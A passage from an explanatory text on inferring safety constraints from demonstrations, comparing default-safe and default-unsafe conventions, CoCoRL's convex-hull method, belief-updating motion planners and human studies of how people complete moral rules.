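A fixed convention works well if nearly all the undetermined regions fall on the same side of the threshold. Suppose twenty storerooms are undetermined, one of them is closed, and the robot has one errand to each. A robot that treats undetermined rooms as unsafe does none of the errands, while one that treats them as safe does nineteen and breaks a rule once. If each completed errand is worth 1, the second robot's total is 17 when the harm from breaking the rule is 2, and −31 when it is 50.

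The threshold applies to a whole route, which may cross several undetermined regions. If a route crosses ten patches of floor and each has an independent 1% chance of being forbidden, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 9.6%. If all ten belong to one aisle that is either entirely open or entirely closed, the chance is still 1%. A robot that assesses each patch separately can therefore take far too much risk or be far too cautious.

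The number of future trips matters too. Suppose the robot could use a shortcut a hundred times and would find out on the first trip whether the shortcut was forbidden. It then risks a harm of 50 once for a possible gain of 100, so it should try the shortcut if *q* is below two thirds. If it would never detect the violation, the harm would recur on every trip and the threshold would still be 2%.

Asking someone whether the region is safe is often better than assuming either answer. Suppose entering a safe region gains 1, entering an unsafe one loses 50, and asking for a reliable answer subtracts 0.1. Asking is then better than entering if the probability *q* that the region is unsafe is above 0.2%, and better than staying out if *q* is below 90%. Whether to treat the region as safe or unsafe by default matters most when nobody is available to answer.

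### Staying within what demonstrators did

Lindner and colleagues build the default-unsafe convention into Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method designed for cumulative constraints. It classifies whole policies, rather than individual states, as safe or unsafe.

The method describes each policy π by its average features **f**(π), the expected totals of certain measurements over a run, with later steps counting for less. A feature can be as fine as the number of visits to one state-action pair or as coarse as the time spent speeding. The method assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features. A policy obeys the constraint when φ · **f**(π) ≤ ξ, where φ is the vector of weights and ξ is the cap on the cost.

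Now take two safe policies and a third whose average features are a mixture of theirs, with a share λ from the first and 1 − λ from the second. Its cost is

λ × (cost of the first) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the second)

Neither cost exceeds the cap, so the mixture's cost cannot exceed it either. This holds for any number of policies and constraints, whatever the weights and caps. The convex hull of the demonstrators' features is the set of all such mixtures. By the safety theorem, every policy whose average features lie in this hull is safe, so the learner can allow it.

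The theorem requires the demonstrators to obey the constraints, but they don't have to be optimal, and the learner doesn't have to know their rewards. An error in the assumed reward can make a likelihood ratio misleading, but it doesn't affect the hull. For a new task, the method turns the faces of the hull into linear constraints, and a standard algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying them.

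Suppose one group of workers takes aisle 1 on 60% of crossings and aisle 3 on 40%, and another takes aisle 1 on 20% and aisle 3 on 80%. If the features count visits to each aisle, the hull allows a robot to take aisle 1 on 20% to 60% of crossings and aisle 3 on the rest. It rules out aisle 4 because neither group uses it, so no mixture of their behavior does either. It also rules out taking aisle 3 every time, even though both groups use that aisle, because a rule might cap traffic there at 80% of crossings. With only one demonstrated policy, the hull is a single point, and the robot has to match that demonstrator's averages to within a small tolerance.

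Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. The true constraints might be exactly the faces of the hull. Every demonstrator would then be safe, so the demonstrations cannot rule this out, but any policy outside the hull would be unsafe. But given the added assumption that rules in this warehouse close aisles and never cap traffic, the learner could let the robot take aisle 3 every time.

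Some policies outside the hull are provably unsafe if the demonstrators are optimal. Suppose the only feature is the share of time spent speeding, which is 5% for one driver and 20% for another. If the second driver's reward is proportional to this share and is higher at 20% than at 5%, it would be higher still at 25%, so a rule must be keeping the driver at 20%. With more features, the same argument proves that some policies beyond each demonstration are unsafe but leaves others undetermined. CoCoRL forbids both kinds, though Lindner and colleagues suggest the undetermined ones as a starting point for choosing what to ask about next.

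The learner estimates the averages from a limited number of runs, so a policy in the estimated hull may slightly exceed a cap. Halving the guaranteed limit on this excess takes about four times as many runs from each demonstrator. A stricter version admits only policies that would be in the hull for every plausible value of the averages, but with few runs there may be no such policies.

### What coarse features leave out

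If the features count visits to each state-action pair, the hull excludes every policy that enters an unvisited state, but with coarser features the hull can admit such a policy. Suppose the learner records only the distance walked and the time spent near forklifts. A route through aisle 4 may have the same averages as a mixture of demonstrated routes. The hull would then admit that route, and the robot could drive under the damaged rack.

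This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. That assumption is false here because neither distance nor time near forklifts accounts for the rack. A learner can't infer rules about anything its features omit, so the choice of features limits it in the same way that the hypothesis class limits methods that infer constraints directly.

### Tests in grids and at an intersection

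Lindner and colleagues ran their main grid test with 100 random seeds on ten-by-ten grids, each with 20 goal cells and 10 cells where constraints capped the number of visits. CoCoRL's policies were always safe, and their reward approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers also tested three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behavior by rewards and penalties alone. None learned safe policies, not even the one given the demonstrators' true rewards. Lindner and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version of the study that used three-by-three grids, also with 100 seeds.

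Rewards alone can fail here. Suppose a rule limits each of two aisles to half of all crossings, so a worker complies only by splitting crossings evenly. To explain this behavior, a learner without constraints has to give both aisles the same reward. Using one aisle every time then earns as much as splitting, so the reward doesn't keep the learner within the cap.

The second test used a simulated car at a four-way intersection, with artificial demonstrators who had different destinations and preferences about speed and heading. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy inside it, and the car fell back on standing still before the intersection, which earned no reward. Every policy the search found in the hull was safe. Inverse reinforcement learning earned a decent reward and usually avoided crashes, since crashes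 also lowered the reward, but it tended to ignore the speed limit and the required distance from other cars.

"Safe" here means within the caps, which allowed collisions on up to 5% of steps and speeding on up to 20%. The fallback also depended on the researchers knowing that it was safe to stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be dangerous. A robot that treats unsettled regions as unsafe needs at least one action known to be safe in each situation, and the demonstrations may not always provide one.

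### Can such a learner do anything new?

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what the experts did, so it cannot meaningfully generalize and may do extremely badly on a new task.

One reply is a theorem about convergence. It assumes that the demonstrators are optimal, that rewards are also weighted sums of the features, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. The true set of safe policies then has flat faces and a finite number of corners, and for every task one of the corners is a best policy. Once a demonstrator has shown that corner, the hull contains it and the learner loses nothing. If there are *V* corners, the chance of losing any reward on a new task is at most δ after

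log(δ/*V*) / log(1 − δ/*V*)

demonstrations. For 10 corners and a 10% chance, that is about 460. But the number of corners can grow very fast with the number of features. By the rule of thumb that Lindner and colleagues give, 4 constraints and 20 features could produce about a million corners, and the formula would then require roughly 170 million demonstrations. This is a worst case. In simple simulations with a single state, CoCoRL did well with few demonstrations, though it needed more as the number of features increased.

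The theorem covers only tasks like those already demonstrated, and its proof partly supports the objection. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the learner's hull, and each corner is a demonstrated policy. As long as rewards are weighted sums and the environment stays the same, CoCoRL cannot do better than the best single demonstration. In the grids, an idealized imitator that stored every demonstrator's policy and picked the best one for each task performed exactly as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals.

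CoCoRL did better than the imitator when the environment changed. The demonstrations came from grids where 20% of moves were random, and both methods were then tested in grids without random moves. Only the imitator's policies broke the caps. CoCoRL's constraints limit how often the robot visits a cell, however the robot gets there, so CoCoRL can search for a new policy that fits the new environment.

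In the intersection experiment, CoCoRL learned only from left and right turns, but the car could still drive straight on safely and earn a good reward. An imitator would have had no policy to copy. CoCoRL could do this because its designers had decided that the direction of travel had no bearing on safety. They described the car with nine features, including one for reaching the goal by going straight, but used only four for the constraints: speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. If they had used all nine, the feature for going straight would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have excluded any policy that went straight.

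The objection therefore holds for fine features. It mostly doesn't hold for coarse ones, although they leave the robot exposed to any hazard they don't measure. Kim and colleagues' own method similarly generalizes because the user has to supply a reasonable set of possible constraints.

### Forbidding only what the data require

Methods that look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations commonly treat a region as safe by default, permitting anything they don't need to forbid to explain the demonstrations. Examples include Scobee and Sastry's method, which adds constraints one at a time, and Chou and colleagues' method, which adds shapes.

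A robot that treats unsettled regions as safe can take on errands almost anywhere. There is also a good argument for doing so when prohibitions are rare. If the prior probability that a region is forbidden is 1 in 100, and demonstrators had no reason to enter it anyway, their absence leaves that probability unchanged. A robot that would gain 1 by entering, and do a harm of 50 if the region is forbidden, should then go in, because the expected harm is only 0.5.

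The principle fails when a hazard is real but no demonstrated task gave a reason to cross it. Suppose a room at the back of the warehouse has a weak floor, and none of the recorded errands leads anywhere near it. The first robot sent to the far side of the room will take the direct route across the weak floor.

How often this happens depends on the mix of errands. Suppose a share *t* of errands would make the room tempting, and that one such errand among the demonstrations is enough for the learner to infer the prohibition. The chance that *K* recorded errands all miss the hazard and the next errand runs into it is

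*t*(1 − *t*)^*K*

This probability is small when *t* is tiny, because the robot hardly ever has a reason to enter the room, and when *t* is large, because the demonstrations would almost certainly have revealed the rule. It is at most about 0.37/*K*, which is 0.18% for 200 errands. With a harm of 50, the expected harm from one such hazard is at most 0.09 per errand, which is acceptable if an errand is worth 1. With a harm of 5,000, it could be as high as 9 per errand, and a building may have many hazards.

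The same expression appears in the proof that CoCoRL converges, where *t* is the chance that a task calls for a particular corner of the safe set. Under either convention, the mistakes come from tasks too rare to show up in the demonstrations but common enough to come up later. A default-unsafe learner loses some reward on such a task, while a default-safe learner breaks a rule. If the robot moves to a job with a different mix of errands, the 0.37/*K* limit no longer holds. The default-unsafe learner may then be unable to do the work, and the default-safe learner may do it dangerously.

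### From guaranteed safe to not guaranteed unsafe

A planner can use more than one convention. In their study of locally optimal demonstrations, Chou and colleagues propose that the planner first apply the strict convention and look for a route entirely within the guaranteed safe region. If that region is too small to contain a route to the goal, the planner looks for one that at least avoids the guaranteed unsafe region.

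A route of the first kind is safe as long as the learner's guarantees hold. A route of the second kind is known only to be "not definitely unsafe". In the warehouse where a single barrier may close aisles 4 and 5, the planner would use aisles 1, 2, 3 and 6 whenever they lead to the goal. It would enter aisle 4 only if it could not complete an errand any other way.

How often the planner needs the second step depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrators. In one example, Chou and colleagues compared two sets of possible cost functions for the same demonstrations. The first set had two unknown weights that could be negative, so the demonstrators might have wanted long paths. Their detours could then be explained without an obstacle, and the learner could guarantee nothing about any state. The second set had twenty unknown weights, but all were positive, so every cost function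 favored short paths and the learner recovered the whole constraint. The difference came from the range of behavior that the cost functions could explain, not the number of unknown weights.

The planner can compute the guaranteed regions in advance or check points as it needs them. In a test where a seven-joint arm served drinks, the learner took 17 seconds to estimate 15 limits from five imperfect human demonstrations, and checking a single point took about 16 seconds on average. A planner may need many checks for one route, so computing the regions in advance is usually more practical for a robot that will do many tasks.

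The two-step rule ignores how likely a prohibition is. In the second step, a route with a 1% chance of crossing forbidden ground counts the same as one with a 90% chance, and the planner takes whichever is shorter. The first step can produce needlessly long routes, because it accepts any detour to avoid the slightest risk.

### Planning with a belief and updating it on the way

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) let the planner weigh these risks. Their method finds every constraint in the chosen family that would make the demonstrations locally optimal, then assigns each one a probability. The planner uses these probabilities to calculate how likely any route is to be safe. In their experiments, these constraints all start with equal probability.

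Suppose a rack extends from the wall, and its far end is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 8 metres out. A route 7 metres from the wall has a 75% chance of being safe. If the robot bumps into the rack there, the end must be between 7 and 8 metres out, so a route at 7.5 metres has a 50% chance of being safe. The planner updates its probabilities in this way whenever it gets new sensor data, then plans again. It can also prepare some alternative routes in advance.

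The method can choose a route by minimizing either the expected number of violations or the travel time divided by the probability that the route is safe. In the rack example, a 20-second route at 7 metres has a 0.75 probability of being safe, so it scores 20/0.75, or about 27, on the second criterion. The planner therefore prefers it to a 30-second route that is certain to be safe. The ratio is the expected total time if the robot keeps making independent 20-second attempts until one succeeds.

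Neither formula includes the size of the harm. A violation counts as one unit in the first and as a wasted attempt in the second. The formulas suit a robot that can bump gently into a shelf and back away, but not one that could bring down a rack. When a violation could cause serious harm, the planner would need to limit its probability directly, which the method allows with a user-chosen threshold.

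Chou and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size, after a single demonstration. No route within the time limit could satisfy every constraint consistent with the demonstration, so a planner that required guaranteed safety would have found none. The method violated constraints 0.54 times per trial on average, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible constraints and aimed to satisfy as many as possible, and 9.10 for a default-safe planner that avoided only the guaranteed unsafe region.

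In the second task, a seven-joint arm had to move from below a shelf to above it, after two demonstrations. On the way, it hit a previously unknown box. The learner had assumed a single box-shaped obstacle, but no single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so it added a second one and planned a wider path. The arm's joints turned through 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 without the demonstrations and the assumption about boxes, and 143.31 with a default-safe planner. The default-safe planner judged each path segment separately, so it did not use a collision on one segment to infer anything about the segments beside it.

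The third task compared the new method with both conventions. A quadrotor had to cross a maze after five demonstrations, which revealed five obstacles but little about their size. The quadrotor could sense obstacles up to two metres away.

| Planner | Average control effort |
|---|---|
| Stays in the guaranteed safe region | 6.29 |
| Default-safe, explores toward the goal | 5.51 |
| Uses a belief and updates it | 1.28 |

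The guaranteed-safe planner avoided everything that might have been an obstacle. The default-safe planner explored a direct passage that was probably a dead end. The belief-based planner inferred from one demonstration that the passage was probably blocked, and went around. It also cut through one uncertain area, because the obstacle there was unlikely to extend far enough to block the way. In this task, an added rule kept the quadrotor out of any state from which a collision would be unavoidable, so it could explore without crashing.

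These differences are large, but the setup of the comparisons with repeated trials gave the new method an advantage. For the two quadrotor tasks, the researchers drew the true constraints at random from the distribution the planner assumed, so its probabilities were correct by design. A planner with a poor prior would misjudge the risks. Planning can also be slow, taking 5 to 20 minutes for the arm.

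The belief also leaves out much of the evidence in missing visits, because it treats a demonstration as equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal. If a hundred crossings avoid aisle 4 and all of them would be locally optimal with or without a closure, the probability of a closure does not change. A likelihood ratio based on the nominal visit probability would increase with every crossing. Combining the two approaches would give the planner better probabilities, but they would depend on a more detailed model of how people choose.

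### What people assume about acts that no rule covers

People face the same problem when they learn rules from a few examples. In *MORAL LEARNING in the OPEN SOCIETY*, Gaus and Nichols tested how people complete a set of moral rules. People who learned rules about what is prohibited tended to assume that everything else was allowed (natural liberty), while those who learned rules about what is permitted tended to assume that everything else was prohibited (residual prohibition).

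*Unspoken Rules* (2018) reports the same pattern across several experiments and derives it from how a helpful teacher would choose examples. Such a teacher would list either what is prohibited or what is allowed, whichever is shorter, so a list of prohibitions suggests that the rest is permitted, and vice versa. Participants who learned one rule of each kind still tended to assume that other acts were allowed, though less so for acts that could do harm. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) extends the research to children and to inferences about obligations.

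The weaker tendency for harmful acts has two possible explanations. People may think a harmful act is more likely to be prohibited, which would be a change in *q*, or they may require a lower probability of prohibition before they will act, which would be a change in the threshold.

A demonstration resembles a permission because it shows something that is allowed. If people reason about demonstrations as they do about rules, they might expect a robot that has watched them to avoid everything they did not do. But this inference from permissions to residual prohibition, where anything not permitted is forbidden, makes most sense when someone chooses the examples in order to teach. A supervisor who leads a robot around a warehouse to show it where it may go is trying to cover the open aisles, unlike a worker who crosses the warehouse to deliver a parcel. If the supervisor would include any given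 open aisle on 90% of such tours, a single tour that skips aisle 4 gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a closure. If the worker would visit aisle 4 on 30% of crossings when it is open, a single crossing that skips it gives a ratio of only about 1.4.
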